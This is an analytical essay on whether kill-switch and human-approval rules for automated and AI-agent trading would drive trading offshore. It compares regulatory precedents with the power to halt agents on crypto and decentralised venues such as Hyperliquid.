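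An established market can lose its business quickly once enough traders leave together. In 1997 most trading in German government bond futures took place on LIFFE, a London exchange. By the end of 1998 almost all of it had moved to a rival electronic exchange in Frankfurt. Traders moved because trading there was cheaper, and regulation had little to do with it.

Regulation AT was the US derivatives regulator's plan for automated trading, which it later abandoned. The revised version, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading* (2016), covered automated trading on all US futures exchanges, so a firm could have avoided it only by going abroad or trading something else. In one of many industry letters on the plan, SIFMA AMG's *Comment Letter on Proposed Regulation Automated Trading, Supplemental Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2017), a group of asset managers with more than $39 trillion under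 management warned that unnecessary burdens could make US futures markets "unattractive in an increasingly competitive global derivatives market".

That warning was about the whole package, including registration, testing and access to source code. DSG (2016), a summary of the letters on the original proposal, reports different objections to the kill switch itself. FIA, the futures industry's association, preferred limits on price and size, and worried that a kill switch could block legitimate orders. CME supported kill switches but thought that requiring them of everyone could create more risk for some firms. The Minneapolis Grain Exchange feared that it would be liable if it cancelled a member's orders. AIMA, which represents hedge funds, wanted separate responses for minor faults, major faults and faults in the last 15 minutes of the trading day. These objections are about rigid drafting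 and don't include a prediction that trading would move.

Some critics also argued both that the industry had already adopted most of the proposed controls and that the controls would be very expensive. One commissioner, in a statement published by the CFTC, called some of the requirements "window dressing" because the industry had already adopted them. The two claims are hard to reconcile, since a firm that already has a working kill switch pays almost nothing extra when a rule requires one. Its new costs come from registration, paperwork and testing, which a regulator can reduce while still requiring the switch. IATP, a policy institute that supported the proposal, argued that it largely wrote existing good practice into law.

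Industry groups made this argument again in 2026, when the CFTC asked which of its rules were holding back financial technology firms. Blockchain Association (2026), a group with more than 100 members in the digital asset industry, replied that regulatory uncertainty encourages firms to build new market infrastructure offshore, where the risk remains but US regulators are less able to see it. Two other crypto organisations argued that legal uncertainty had pushed developers overseas, according to AskFuzz's *Hyperliquid Seeks DeFi Rule Exemption From CFTC*.

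Cboe (2026) took the opposing view in the same consultation, warning the CFTC about "regulatory arbitrage disguised as innovation". The exchange operator wants businesses that perform equivalent functions to face equivalent rules. It acknowledged that people might see it as an established company protecting its position. That suspicion has some basis, but the crypto groups have an equally clear interest in lighter rules.

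None of these 2026 letters is about halting a faulty trading system. The Blockchain Association complains that firms do not know which rules apply to them, and a clear halt requirement would reduce that uncertainty. Earlier industry comments on AI were not about trading moving to other venues. FinanceFeeds' *FIA urges CFTC to regulate use cases rather than AI itself* reports that FIA, CME and the exchange group ICE asked the CFTC in a 2024 letter to regulate uses of AI instead of the technology itself, because AI is hard to define.

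### Four ways that trading can leave

People often use the phrase "trading moving offshore" to mean different things. Suppose a new rule makes it more expensive for a fund in Chicago to trade share index futures by algorithm.

| Outcome | What the fund does | Trading volume in Chicago | Can US authorities still halt its orders? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trade moves venue | Trades similar futures in Singapore | Falls, and rises in Singapore | Only with Singapore's help |
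| The firm moves country | Reopens in Dubai but still trades in Chicago | Stays the same | Yes, through the exchange or the broker |
| The trader switches instrument | Replaces the futures with a private contract with a bank | Falls, and rises in the other instrument | Partly, depending on the rules for that instrument |
| The activity stops | Closes the strategy | Falls, with no increase elsewhere | There is nothing left to halt |

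A fall in domestic trading volume is weak evidence that trading has moved abroad. If monthly domestic trading in a product falls from $100 billion to $80 billion and trading in the same product rises by $5 billion on a foreign venue, at most a quarter of the lost trading moved there. The other $15 billion either went into different instruments or stopped.

If a firm moves its office but continues to trade on the same exchange, the exchange's kill switch works as before. If a firm shuts down a badly controlled strategy, the rule may have worked as intended. Displacement should worry a regulator most when the same risky trading continues on a venue with weaker controls and can still harm the home market, for example because prices on the two venues are closely linked.

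### What it costs to move

A firm has a financial reason to move when:

rule's cost per dollar traded > extra trading cost per dollar elsewhere + legal risk per dollar elsewhere

The extra cost of trading at a new venue includes worse prices, higher fees and the expense of setting up there, spread over several years. The legal risks for firms that move include penalties for evading their home country's halt requirement and a foreign court refusing to enforce their contracts.

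Suppose a firm trades $250 billion a year and spends $2 million a year maintaining and testing its kill switch, or 0.08 basis points of its trading (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent). If prices are one basis point worse at a venue that doesn't require a kill switch, moving all its trading there would save the firm $2 million a year but cost it $25 million.

Including the rule's other costs changes little. Ten mistaken halts a year at $100,000 each would add $1 million, bringing the total to 0.12 basis points. A 5% chance each year of a $20 million penalty for evading the rule would add $1 million, or 0.04 basis points, to the expected cost of leaving. The $2 million estimate is probably too high, since a sensible firm would pay for most of a kill switch even without the rule.

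Whether a halt requirement moves trading depends mainly on the difference in prices between venues, which varies widely. A firm trading popular index futures may find nothing comparable abroad. A large bank trading swaps with other large banks may get almost the same price in London as in New York, so even a small regulatory cost could determine where it records the trade.

The difference can also shrink if many firms move together, as they did with German bond futures. Suppose it falls from one basis point to 0.03 as orders arrive at the new venue. Leaving then costs the firm 0.07 basis points, including the legal risk, and saves 0.08. The gain of 0.01 basis points, or $250,000 a year, might not cover the firm's legal fees. A kill switch requirement alone therefore gives firms little reason to organise a mass departure, though it could add slightly to other reasons for leaving.

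### Why approval of every order is different

Approval of every order, unlike a kill switch, delays sound orders as well as faulty ones.

Suppose the same firm earns 1.2 basis points on its $250 billion of trading, or $30 million a year, by quoting prices updated many times a second. If a person had to approve each price, it would be out of date by the time the firm quoted it, so the strategy would earn nothing.

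| Rule at home | Annual profit if the firm stays | Annual profit if it moves |
|---|---|---|
| No requirement | $30 million | $5 million |
| Kill switch | $28 million | $5 million |
| Human approval of every order | Nothing | $5 million |

The firm now gives up nothing by leaving, although the other venue is no more attractive than before. The firm will move if its legal risk and relocation costs total less than $5 million a year. Otherwise, it will close the strategy.

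Hiring more people to review orders would not solve the problem, because the firm's prices would still be five seconds old. If the firm's average trade is $10,000 and it sends ten orders for every trade, it sends 250 million orders a year. Reviewing each one for five seconds would take about 347,000 hours, so the firm would also need more than 230 reviewers working 1,500 hours a year each.

The cost is much lower for a slow investment agent. Suppose a fund's agent places 20 orders a day of $100,000 each, and a person spends two minutes reviewing each one. Over 250 trading days, the reviews take 167 hours. At $100 an hour, they cost about $17,000, or a third of a basis point of the $500 million traded. The fund would probably stay if trading elsewhere cost one basis point more. Holding only large or unusual orders for approval would reduce the cost further.

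The argument that regulation moves trading to other venues is therefore much stronger against mandatory human approval than against a mandatory kill switch, and it is strongest for market makers and other very fast traders. If a rule requires "human oversight" without specifying which of the two it means, it could drive away firms that would readily have installed a kill switch.

### Fixed costs and small firms

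Two firms may need much the same software, tests and staff even if one trades a thousand times as much as the other, so the smaller firm would pay far more per dollar traded. The table compares a firm that pays the full $2 million for its own system with one that pays $20,000 a year for a share of its broker's system.

| Firm's annual trading | Own system at $2 million | Share of a broker's system at $20,000 |
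|---|---|---|
| $250 billion | 0.08 basis points | 0.0008 basis points |
| $25 billion | 0.8 basis points | 0.008 basis points |
| $2.5 billion | 8 basis points | 0.08 basis points |
| $250 million | 80 basis points | 0.8 basis points |

A firm trading less than $20 billion a year would pay more than one basis point of its trading volume for its own system. A small firm would normally build something cheaper, but staff costs are harder to reduce. The letter *CFTC Rule 1.17, Regulation AT or Relegation AT* quotes testimony by J. Christopher Giancarlo, then a CFTC commissioner, that Regulation AT would force small firms to hire people to watch their algorithms continuously. For a firm trading $2.5 billion a year, two such employees at $150,000 each would cost 1.2 basis points.

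When Giancarlo voted against the revised proposal, he repeated his concern about its effect on small participants (*Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo*, 2016). According to DSG's summary, the Mercatus Center, a US research centre that generally favours lighter regulation, said small firms would struggle to keep trading and monitoring staff separate. It also said the proposal seemed to rule out outside consultants, who might be cheaper than employees.

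These costs may not push small firms abroad, because moving has fixed costs too. A firm gains nothing if each year it saves $300,000 on monitoring but spends $500,000 on a foreign office, new exchange memberships and local lawyers. It is more likely to use a broker's system, sell itself to a larger firm or close. One trading adviser warned that Regulation AT could lead to consolidation if it covered investment models. Consolidation would make a halt at one firm riskier, because a market with a few large firms depends more on each of them.

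Exchanges face the same problem. Two small US exchanges, Nodal and OneChicago, asked the CFTC to consider how much its testing requirements would cost venues of their size. A rule with high fixed costs for venues could push trading towards the largest exchanges. These may be the best supervised, so such a shift would not necessarily weaken oversight.

### The closest evidence: broker checks in the United States

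Rule 15c3-5, the US market access rule, is the closest equivalent to a halt requirement that researchers have studied in detail. Its final provision, which ended clients' unchecked access to the market, took effect in November 2011.

Adam Afshar, who ran the AI-based trading firm Hyde Park Global Investments, warned at the time that the rule could create a two-tier market in which brokers traded faster than their customers, Markets Media reported. He thought this could cause significant damage.

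Chakrabarty, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Unfiltered market access and liquidity*, found that the checks slowed orders and forced some strategies that depended on speed out of the market, but the market became better for other traders. To see why, suppose a market maker offers shares at $50.01 and news makes them worth $50.05. If a fast trader buys 1,000 shares before the market maker can update its price, the market maker loses $40, and it has to recover such losses by charging everyone else slightly more. Slowing the fastest orders gave market makers more time to change their prices, so they lost less in this way. Competition made them pass the whole benefit on to the people who traded against their quotes, as lower trading costs.

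Even a very short check can have this effect. Races to trade at an outdated price in London are often won by 5 to 10 microseconds, about as long as a modern broker's check takes.

Afshar was right that the rule would put some fast traders at a disadvantage, but he feared it would raise trading costs, and on average they fell. Of the four outcomes, the clearest is that some activity stopped, at least in US shares. These traders could have used their technology in futures or foreign markets, which the rule did not cover. Their departure did not start the spiral that the displacement argument predicts, because prices improved after they left.

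A kill switch should drive out even fewer strategies, because it adds no delay to orders before someone triggers it. The study is weaker evidence about small firms, or about a rule that applies in only one of several competing markets. Almost every venue for US shares was subject to the same checks, so traders had few other places to trade those shares.

### Germany's high-frequency trading law

Germany's High-Frequency Trading Act took effect in May 2013. FIA's *Regulating automated trading* (2014) lists the three requirements that mattered most to the Eurex derivatives exchange and its members. High-frequency traders needed a licence, firms had to label orders generated by algorithms, and exchanges had to limit the ratio of orders to trades and charge fees for excessive use of their systems.

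Researchers used the German law to study how fast traders keep prices aligned across venues. If a share costs €50.00 in Frankfurt and €50.02 on a rival platform, a fast trader normally buys in Frankfurt and sells on the rival platform until the difference disappears. Martin Haferkorn's *High-Frequency Trading and Its Role in Fragmented Markets* found that high-frequency trading made markets more efficient in this respect, according to a summary of the paper. After the law, prices of large companies' shares differed more between Deutsche Börse and BATS Chi-X, a competing platform based in London.

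This suggests that some fast traders did less to keep prices in the two markets aligned, or did it more slowly. It does not show that trading moved from Frankfurt to London, because prices could have diverged while volume on both platforms stayed the same. Evidence of displacement would have to come from each platform's share of trading.

The German law also did much more than a halt requirement would. Limits on the ratio of orders to trades affect a market maker all day, because it constantly cancels and replaces its quotes. If it sends 100 orders for every trade and the limit is 50, it must change its strategy or pay more. According to BaFin (2014), Germany's financial regulator, the act also set a minimum tick size (the smallest permitted price change) and amended several other laws. Any of these measures could have caused an effect on prices, so the case is only weak evidence about kill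 switches.

### Algorithmic trading in the EU since 2018

The EU's kill switch requirement has applied since January 2018. ESMA reported in its 2026 briefing that the use of computers in trading has increased further since 2022. If the requirement had driven away much algorithmic trading, European regulators should have noticed a decline instead.

This is reassuring, but it cannot show what effect the requirement had, because algorithmic trading might have grown faster without it. The requirement also took effect on the same day as the rest of MiFID II, which changed how firms report trades, pay for research and use dark pools. Because so much changed at once and no similar market was exempt, nobody can isolate the effect of a kill switch.

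A much larger shift came three years later, in January 2021, just after the UK left the EU's single market. That month, about €9.2 billion of shares a day changed hands in Amsterdam and about €8.6 billion in London, which had previously been Europe's largest centre for share trading. Trading moved within days because EU law required EU firms to trade many shares on venues in the EU or in countries the EU recognised, which did not include the UK. Trading platforms had prepared by opening branches in Amsterdam. The kill switch rules had the same wording in both places, so they cannot explain the move.

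### What happened after costlier rules

Sweden's tax on share trading is the classic example of a rule that drove trading abroad. From 1984, investors who traded through a Swedish broker paid 0.5% on each purchase and each sale, and in 1986 the rate doubled to 1% (100 basis points). *Transaction Taxes and the Behavior of the Swedish Stock Market* (Steven Umlauf, 1993) found that 60% of trading in the 11 most active Swedish share classes then moved to London. The 1% tax was 1,250 times as expensive per trade as the kill switch in the example above. Investors also owed the tax on every trade, whereas most of a kill switch's cost is fixed.

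Sweden's tax on share trading was easy to avoid because it applied to Swedish brokers' services and not to the shares. *International Experiences with Securities Transaction Taxes* (Campbell and Froot, 1994) found that foreign investors moved their trading offshore, while Swedish investors mostly traded less. When Sweden extended the tax to bonds in 1989, bond trading fell by about 85% in the first week, and investors switched to similar untaxed instruments.

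France's 2012 tax instead charged 0.2% on purchases of shares in French companies worth more than €1 billion, wherever the trade took place, so a French investor could not avoid it by buying the shares in London. The tax applied to each investor's net purchases at the end of the day and exempted market making, so a fast trader that bought and sold the same number of shares usually paid nothing. Jean-Edouard Colliard and Peter Hoffmann (2017), in *Financial Transaction Taxes, Market Composition, and Liquidity*, found that trading volume fell by about 10% compared with similar untaxed shares, and that the mix of investors shifted from short-term to long-term.

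The French tax was 250 times the kill switch cost in the example, yet it caused only a modest fall in trading. France also taxed orders that high-frequency traders cancelled, but that tax covered only firms operating in France and raised almost no money. The two taxes suggest that which firms a rule covers matters as much as how much it costs them.

In 2018 the EU capped the quantity of dark trading rather than raising its price. For each share, a single dark pool could handle no more than 4% of all EU trading over 12 months under certain exemptions, and all dark pools together no more than 8%. If trading exceeded a cap, the pools had to stop using those exemptions for six months. The first suspensions affected more than 700 shares. Johann, Putniņš and colleagues (2019), in *Quasi-Dark Trading*, found that much of the trading moved to "quasi-dark" alternatives, such as very short auctions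 that reveal little about orders in advance, rather than to the open exchanges regulators favoured.

These traders wanted to hide their orders, and they chose the nearest legal substitute. A halt requirement takes away nothing that customers want from a venue, so it gives them less reason to look for a substitute. The caps are a better guide to what might happen if a regulator banned AI agents from certain venues or limited their share of trading. Firms would then probably look for the nearest arrangement that fell outside the definition of an agent.

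China's limits on share index futures were the most severe. In September 2015, after a market crash, the country's financial futures exchange began to treat opening more than 10 contracts in one product in a day as abnormal trading. It also raised the deposit for speculative positions to 40% of their value and increased the fee for closing a position on the day it was opened twentyfold, to 0.23%. Trading volume fell by about 99% from its peak in June. Foreign investors could use similar futures in Singapore, but capital controls made this difficult for most mainland investors, so much of the trading seems to have stopped.

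A limit of 10 contracts a day affects healthy trading as much as faulty trading. A kill switch rule would have a comparable effect only if firms had to use the switch almost every day. But the Chinese case shows what could happen if every order required approval, because that would also limit how much a firm could trade on an ordinary day.

US rules on swap trading moved trading for a different reason. From February 2014, the CFTC required many standard interest-rate swaps involving US firms to trade on electronic platforms, where customers could compare several dealers' prices. *Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2020) found that liquidity measures improved by 12 to 19% for the swaps most affected, compared with a control group. Dealers moved their trading of euro swaps with each other from the United States to Europe.

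The move was fairly cheap because large dealers already had offices in both places and traded with the same few banks. The dealers also had a strong motive to move, since the new platforms exposed them to more competition. Benos and colleagues concluded that the dealers' behaviour was consistent with an attempt to protect their market power. A rule can therefore benefit customers and still drive some trading away. A kill switch does not reveal a dealer's prices to competitors, but dealers could move just as easily if a halt rule became expensive enough to justify it.

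In all these cases, trading moved or stopped when a rule made each trade noticeably more expensive, limited how much people could trade, or threatened a profitable way of doing business. A kill switch requirement normally does none of these, but requiring human approval of every order would both limit trading and threaten a profitable way of doing business.

### Rules that are harder to avoid

Regulators can attach a halt requirement to the trader, the broker or the venue. A rule on traders is the easiest to escape, because a firm can change its legal form or its address. SIFMA AMG pointed out, for example, that if two fund managers used identical algorithms and sent their orders through the same broker, Regulation AT could cover only one of them because that manager was registered with the CFTC for unrelated reasons.

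The revised proposal would have narrowed the rule to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months. A firm averaging 20,500 could have avoided the requirement by trading 3% less. To make avoidance harder, the CFTC planned to combine the trading of companies under common control, so that a firm could not escape the rule by splitting in two. It also planned to keep a firm within the rule until it had stayed below the threshold for two consecutive six-month periods. SIFMA AMG complained that the threshold calculation would be a burden for many firms.

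SIFMA AMG proposed putting the controls at the broker and the exchange, so that a trader would need its own only if it sent algorithmic orders directly to the exchange. This works well for small firms because the broker can spread the cost over many clients. It also removes most of the benefit of moving a firm to another country, since the firm's orders would still pass through the same broker.

The US market access rule already works this way. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) applies it to brokers with access to an exchange or an alternative trading system, a category that includes dark pools, so a client cannot avoid the checks by asking its broker to use a dark pool. Citadel, a large US trading group, asked for similar consistency in Regulation AT, arguing that controls should not depend on a firm's registration or how it connects to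 the exchange. Better Markets, a group that campaigns for stricter financial regulation, wanted the CFTC to define precisely when an order counts as "routed" through a broker, so that firms could not exploit the distinction.

Sweden's tax applied to trades through Swedish brokers, and it failed because the same shares could be traded in London without one. A halt requirement on brokers could be avoided in the same way. It works best when the venue accepts orders only from brokers subject to the requirement and has no close competitor abroad. Applying the requirement to the venue as well helps, because the venue can stop any order it receives, whoever sent it.

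France avoided Sweden's problem by tying its tax to the shares, wherever they trade. This is harder to do with a halt, because a tax authority can collect tax on a foreign trade weeks later, while a kill switch has to work within seconds. That requires the cooperation of the venue or someone with access to it.

Rules can also cover foreign firms that trade in the home market. Germany required high-frequency traders in its markets to have a licence wherever they were based (Markets Media, 2014). This removes the advantage of relocating, but some foreign firms may decide that the market is not worth the cost of a licence. The EU demands less of clients that trade through brokers and relies on the broker's duties instead. ESMA notes that only authorised investment firms and banks may give clients this kind of market access. A trader in Singapore can therefore send orders to Paris without an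 EU licence, but a European broker must be able to stop those orders.

An AI agent can run on a server in another country, so a rule that depended on the location of the model or its developer would be easy to avoid. If the duty falls on the broker, a regulator does not need to find out where the agent runs, or even whether the trader is using one.

For firms active in several countries, the main problem may be duplicate requirements. According to DSG's summary, AIMA asked the CFTC to accept compliance with the EU's algorithmic trading rules in place of compliance with Regulation AT. Suppose a firm trades $10 billion a year and each country's rules require separate tests and reports costing $500,000. Complying with two sets of rules would cost $1 million, or one basis point of its trading volume. Mutual recognition would halve that cost and give the firm less reason to leave either market.

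IATP suggested that the CFTC define algorithmic trading in much the same way as the EU, to make it easier to negotiate recognition later. The EU and the United States did something similar in December 2017, when they recognised many of each other's derivatives trading venues so that banks could use venues on either side to meet both sets of trading rules.

Recognizing a foreign rule in place of a domestic one works only if the two achieve roughly the same result. The United States would have difficulty asking the EU to accept its rules for trading firms, because it withdrew a proposal to require those firms to be able to cancel their orders. Hong Kong's requirement would match the EU's more closely. Regulators would also need to exchange information quickly and agree on who can order a halt. If a faulty algorithm in New York were trading in Frankfurt at 3 a.m. New York time, the German exchange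 should be able to stop it without waiting for a US official to respond.

All of these designs need a broker or venue that a cooperating regulator can reach. They do little about a trade between two foreign firms on an uncooperative foreign venue, or on a platform where no operator can refuse an order.

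## Kill switches on crypto and decentralised exchanges

On most crypto venues somebody can stop a faulty trader, but it may take half an hour or more, and whoever has that power is often neither the trader nor a conventional exchange. In March 2025, for example, the operators of the Hyperliquid blockchain shut a whole market and chose the price at which every position closed. AI agents trade on such venues more because of open programming access, high leverage, continuous hours and the lack of identity checks than because of halt rules.

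### The venues and their size

Offshore crypto exchanges such as Binance, Bybit and OKX are companies that hold customers' money and match orders on their own computers. Their most popular product is the perpetual future, a contract that follows an asset's price and never expires. When the contract costs more than the asset, buyers regularly pay sellers, which pulls the prices back together. Chitra (2025), in *Autodeleveraging*, puts trading in perpetuals on centralised exchanges at almost $58.5 trillion in 2024. These companies can suspend an account much as a conventional exchange can, though a foreign regulator may be unable to make them do it.

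A decentralised exchange runs on a blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain. Validators, who run some of those computers, agree on each new entry. Hyperliquid Labs (2025), the developer of Hyperliquid, told the CFTC in a letter that every order, trade and cancellation on the exchange goes on the blockchain, and that traders post collateral from wallets they control. The platform handled $730 billion of trading between July and September 2026, according to iProUP's *Hyperliquid mueve u$s730.000 millones y las acciones ganan terreno en su plataforma* (2026).

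Much of this trading is no longer in crypto. Outside teams, called builders, can open markets on Hyperliquid in contracts that track shares, commodities and indices. These markets overtook the platform's own crypto contracts for the first time on July 8, according to The Defiant's *Builder-Deployed Markets Overtake Crypto on Hyperliquid*. In the last full week of November, they made up 40.7% of Hyperliquid's $65.3 billion in perpetual volume, according to EconoTimes' *Hyperliquid Perpetual Volume Falls 16.8%* (2026). Hyperliquid therefore competes more directly than before with exchanges subject to halt rules.

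Hyperliquid is still small compared with its centralised rivals. It accounted for 7% of the value of all outstanding perpetuals in May, according to Miller (2026) in *Hyperliquid's Growth Signals a Shift in Decentralized Trading*. By that figure, most offshore trading still takes place on exchanges run by a company that can close an account.

Prediction markets sell contracts that pay a fixed sum, usually $1, if an event happens. Kalshi is a US exchange supervised by the CFTC, while Polymarket has a US-regulated venue and an international one that runs on a blockchain. DeFi Rate's *Prediction Market Volume Nears $20B as Polymarket US Takes Bigger Share* (2026) put trading on the three venues at $19.46 billion in one week of late September. Kalshi had 80.5% of that, according to ReadWrite's *Prediction Market Volume Hits $19.46B* (2026), so most of this trading was already on a regulated venue.

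### How much of the trading comes from AI

Published estimates of AI's share of crypto trading vary too much to be useful. BlockEden.xyz's *When Machines Outpace Humans* (2026), a company blog post from early March, put AI-driven bots at 58% of crypto trading volume and AI agents at over 30% of prediction market activity. Eleven days later, the same blog published Noda's *AI Now Drives 65–80% of Crypto Trading Volume* (2026). The higher figure includes algorithmic market makers, and by that definition most professional share trading would also count as AI.

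A report from the investment firm DWF Ventures gives a lower figure of about 19%, but that figure covers all blockchain activity, which includes much besides trading. Most of the agents in the report work as analysts or assistants while people set the goals, according to *17,000 AI Agents Hit DeFi Since 2025* (Merchant, 2026).

The most careful count, by the crypto firm Arrakis (2026), is also the least conclusive. Arrakis studied about 175,000 wallets that traded $161 billion in seven of Hyperliquid's builder markets. It identified market makers by how often they cancelled orders, arbitrage programs by their bursts of trading, and people mainly by the labels that Hyperliquid's website and some trading apps attach to orders.

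| Type of trader | Share of volume |
|---|---|
| Market makers | 11.8% |
| Arbitrage programs | 4.2% |
| Retail traders | 12.8% |
| Unclassified | 71.2% |

Programs could account for anything from 16% to 87% of this trading, and both limits are uncertain. Hyperliquid's website does not label limit orders, so a person who places only limit orders looks like a bot. Arrakis may also have counted some bots as people, because it classed a wallet as retail if it paid to trade through an outside app, and some of those apps sell algorithmic trading. The data do not distinguish language-model agents from fixed-rule programs. Hyperliquid does not publish a split between agents and people, according to TensorFeed, a small AI news site.

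One supplier's figures suggest that consumer agents account for a tiny part of trading on Hyperliquid. Senpi (2026), which launched personal trading agents for the exchange in February, said its systems had handled more than $100 million since January. That is about 0.15% of Hyperliquid's weekly trading volume, and some of the $100 million was traded before the agents launched.

### Who can stop an agent on a blockchain

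| Who has the power | What they can stop | What they leave in place |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's owner | The agent, its permissions and its funds | Open orders and positions, until the owner deals with them |
| A website or app | Orders through that site | Orders sent directly or through another app |
| People with a contract's pause key | One platform, or one of its functions | The agent's trading elsewhere |
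| A builder on Hyperliquid | The builder's own markets | All other markets |
| Validators | A market, an address or a whole blockchain | Other blockchains |
| A stablecoin issuer | Movement of its coin from a chosen address | Other coins, and positions already open |

How easily an owner can stop a trading agent depends on which key the agent has. Hyperliquid lets an owner create a separate key that can trade but not withdraw money. If the agent malfunctions, the owner stops the program, revokes that key, cancels the open orders with the main key and then decides what to do about the position. An agent that has a copy of the main key is much harder to stop, because nobody can revoke the main key. The owner would have to close the positions and move the money to a new wallet while the agent was still trading.

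Limiting the funds an agent can reach works better than racing to stop it. An agent whose wallet holds $20,000 can usually lose no more than that, even if nobody is monitoring it. On many blockchains, a wallet also gives a trading contract permission to take coins up to a set amount. A $500 permission limits the loss to $500, but an unlimited one remains in force after the agent is switched off, until the owner cancels it.

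Agents can have pre-trade controls as well. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) describes an agent that traded on Polymarket and rejected trades when prices were stale, its confidence was low, there were too few orders in the market or it had already staked too much on one event. Of 59 recorded trading decisions, 44 passed these filters. A fault in the trading software could disable them, as it could any control inside that software.

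Blocking a website does little to stop an agent. The terms of use for Hyperliquid's main site prohibit trading by US persons, according to Hyperliquid Labs, but a program can send its orders straight to the blockchain. People can also trade through other apps. Arrakis found that 6,569 wallets had traded in the seven markets through Phantom, a wallet app.

Many platforms have a pause function that a few key-holders can use. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) describes one at the lending platform Liqwid, where a single signature from the core team should halt part of the system within 5 to 15 minutes. A group of guardians can also pause it, but more slowly. Either pause stops everyone who uses that part of the platform, so it resembles a circuit breaker more than a firm's own kill switch.

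Builders have a similar power over the Hyperliquid markets they open. A builder can halt trading, which cancels all orders and settles every position at the current reference price. According to Talos, a trading technology firm, each builder must also lock up 500,000 of Hyperliquid's HYPE tokens, which it risks forfeiting and which are worth about $27 million at the price Talos gives. One builder, Trade.xyz, ran the markets that produced 96% of the volume in Arrakis's study, so a regulator who wanted to stop trading in them would have needed to contact only one business.

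Validators can go further by pausing a whole blockchain or blocking particular addresses. In 2022 an attacker created $586 million of tokens by exploiting a bridge, a link between blockchains, on Binance's BNB Chain. Validators paused the blockchain and froze about $430 million, according to *SoK* (2024), a survey of such attacks. The pause also held up everyone else using the blockchain. In May 2025 the validators of the Sui blockchain refused transactions only from two addresses, which held $162 million stolen from the Cetus exchange. Validators with 90.9% of the voting stake later approved the recovery of the money. A scan cited by Elem and Talmon found that 16 of 166 blockchains could freeze funds and that another 19 could add this ability with fairly small changes.

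The last group is the issuers of stablecoins, tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million in wallets linked to Venezuela's state oil company. A freeze stops an agent from moving its coins but does not close its positions. If a platform keeps many customers' coins at one address, the issuer cannot freeze one customer's share without freezing the rest.

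Freezing an address may not be enough. After a theft in November 2025, Sonic Labs froze the suspected attacker's addresses on its blockchain within two hours, but the attacker still got away with 78.5% of the money, using signed permissions that let a different address move the coins. Anyone who halts an agent should therefore cancel its permissions as well as its access.

### When nobody has the power

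Some developers deliberately remove the pause function so that nobody can seize or censor the platform. Balancer, a decentralised exchange, gave some of its pools a pause power that expired after a fixed period. When an attacker found a flaw in November 2025, nobody could pause the pools whose period had ended, but the team limited losses in newer pools of similar design by pausing them. In 2023, an attacker took $197 million from Euler, a lending platform without an immediate override, and users depended on negotiations with the thief to get it back.

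A runaway agent on such a platform stops when its owner stops it or its money runs out. If the owner has lost the key, the agent keeps trading until the money is gone.

Even where someone has the power to intervene, using it takes time. Elem and Talmon verified the details of 52 interventions. People who held keys took a median of about 30 minutes to contain an incident, councils took 60 to 90 minutes, and community votes took days or weeks. These times are measured from the first credible alert, so the full delay was longer. Most of these incidents were thefts, which may be harder to recognise than a trading fault. But at Knight Capital's average loss of $10 million a minute, 30 minutes would cost $300 million.

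The study also weighs speed against the drawbacks of giving anyone this power:

expected cost = cost of concentrating power + chance of an incident × (time to stop it × loss per minute + disruption to other users)

Suppose a platform holds $100 million and has a 5% chance each year of a fault that drains $1 million a minute. Ignoring disruption, the expected loss is $1.5 million a year if key-holders stop the fault in 30 minutes and $3.75 million if a council takes 75 minutes. A three-day vote saves nothing because the money is gone after 100 minutes, so the expected loss is $5 million a year. Giving a few people the keys is then better than relying on a vote if users value the cost of trusting them at less than $3.5 million a year. Elem and Talmon accept that nobody can measure that cost with much confidence, and supporters and opponents of decentralisation disagree about it more than any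 other part of the calculation.

### The JELLY market, March 2025

Hyperliquid has a vault, a pool of users' money that makes markets and takes over some positions when traders no longer have enough collateral to keep them open. In March 2025 a trader bet heavily against JELLY, a little-known token, and the vault took over the position. This left the vault short 392 million tokens, so it lost $3.92 million each time the price rose by one cent.

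The price then climbed, allegedly because the same trader was manipulating it, and Binance and OKX drew more attention to JELLY by listing their own contracts on it. At the worst point the vault was down $13.5 million, according to cryptonewz's *HyperLiquid Delists JELLY After Vault Squeezed in $13M Tussle* (2025). Hyperliquid's validators "convened and voted to delist JELLY perps", according to the platform's statement, which ForkLog reproduced.

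They also set the price at which all positions closed. FXStreet (2025) reported that they chose $0.0095, the price at which the trader had opened the short position, and that the vault ended with a profit of $703,000. That profit implies that the vault had taken on the position at about $0.0113 a token.

| Closing price | Result for the vault | Result for a trader who had bought 1 million tokens at 2 cents |
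|---|---|---|
| $0.0095, the validators' choice | $0.7 million profit | $10,500 loss |
| $0.037555, the price later used for refunds | $10.3 million loss | $17,555 profit |

The choice of price was therefore worth $11 million to the vault, at the expense of traders who had bet on a rise. The Defiant reported that the foundation that supports Hyperliquid later refunded those traders at the higher price, except for addresses the foundation had flagged as suspicious.

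The halt ended a loss that had no obvious limit, on a platform that people often describe as beyond anyone's control. But the validators also chose a closing price that rescued the platform's own vault. An exchange can avoid this conflict by publishing in advance the rule that sets the closing price. Hyperliquid instead changed how validators vote. According to AMBCrypto, since late March 2025 they have voted on the blockchain to delist a market, and the delisting happens automatically once validators with enough stake agree. Everyone can now see who voted, but how fast a market closes still depends on how quickly validators respond.

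Chitra, who works for the crypto risk firm Gauntlet, thinks such a rescue would have been nearly impossible on a fully decentralised exchange. He calls Hyperliquid a hybrid, where anyone can deposit and withdraw but a smaller group controls prices and markets. That group matters more to a regulator than the label "decentralised".

### Automatic closing on 10 October 2025

Later that year, Hyperliquid closed users' positions automatically under preset rules. Suppose a trader puts up $1,000 to buy $10,000 of a token. The exchange tries to sell the position once the price has fallen by 9%, while some of the $1,000 is left. If the price drops so fast that the exchange can sell only at 12% below the starting price, the loss is $1,200 and somebody has to cover the missing $200.

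When a trader loses more money than they put up, an insurance fund normally covers the rest. If the fund is not enough, the exchange uses "autodeleveraging", which takes the money from traders on the winning side. For example, if the price falls 12%, someone who bet $10,000 on a fall would have made $1,200. If the loser's money ran out when the price was down 10%, the exchange closes the winner's position at that price, so the winner gets $1,000 and the other $200 covers the shortfall. Hyperliquid and most other exchanges start with the winners who have the highest combination of profit and leverage.

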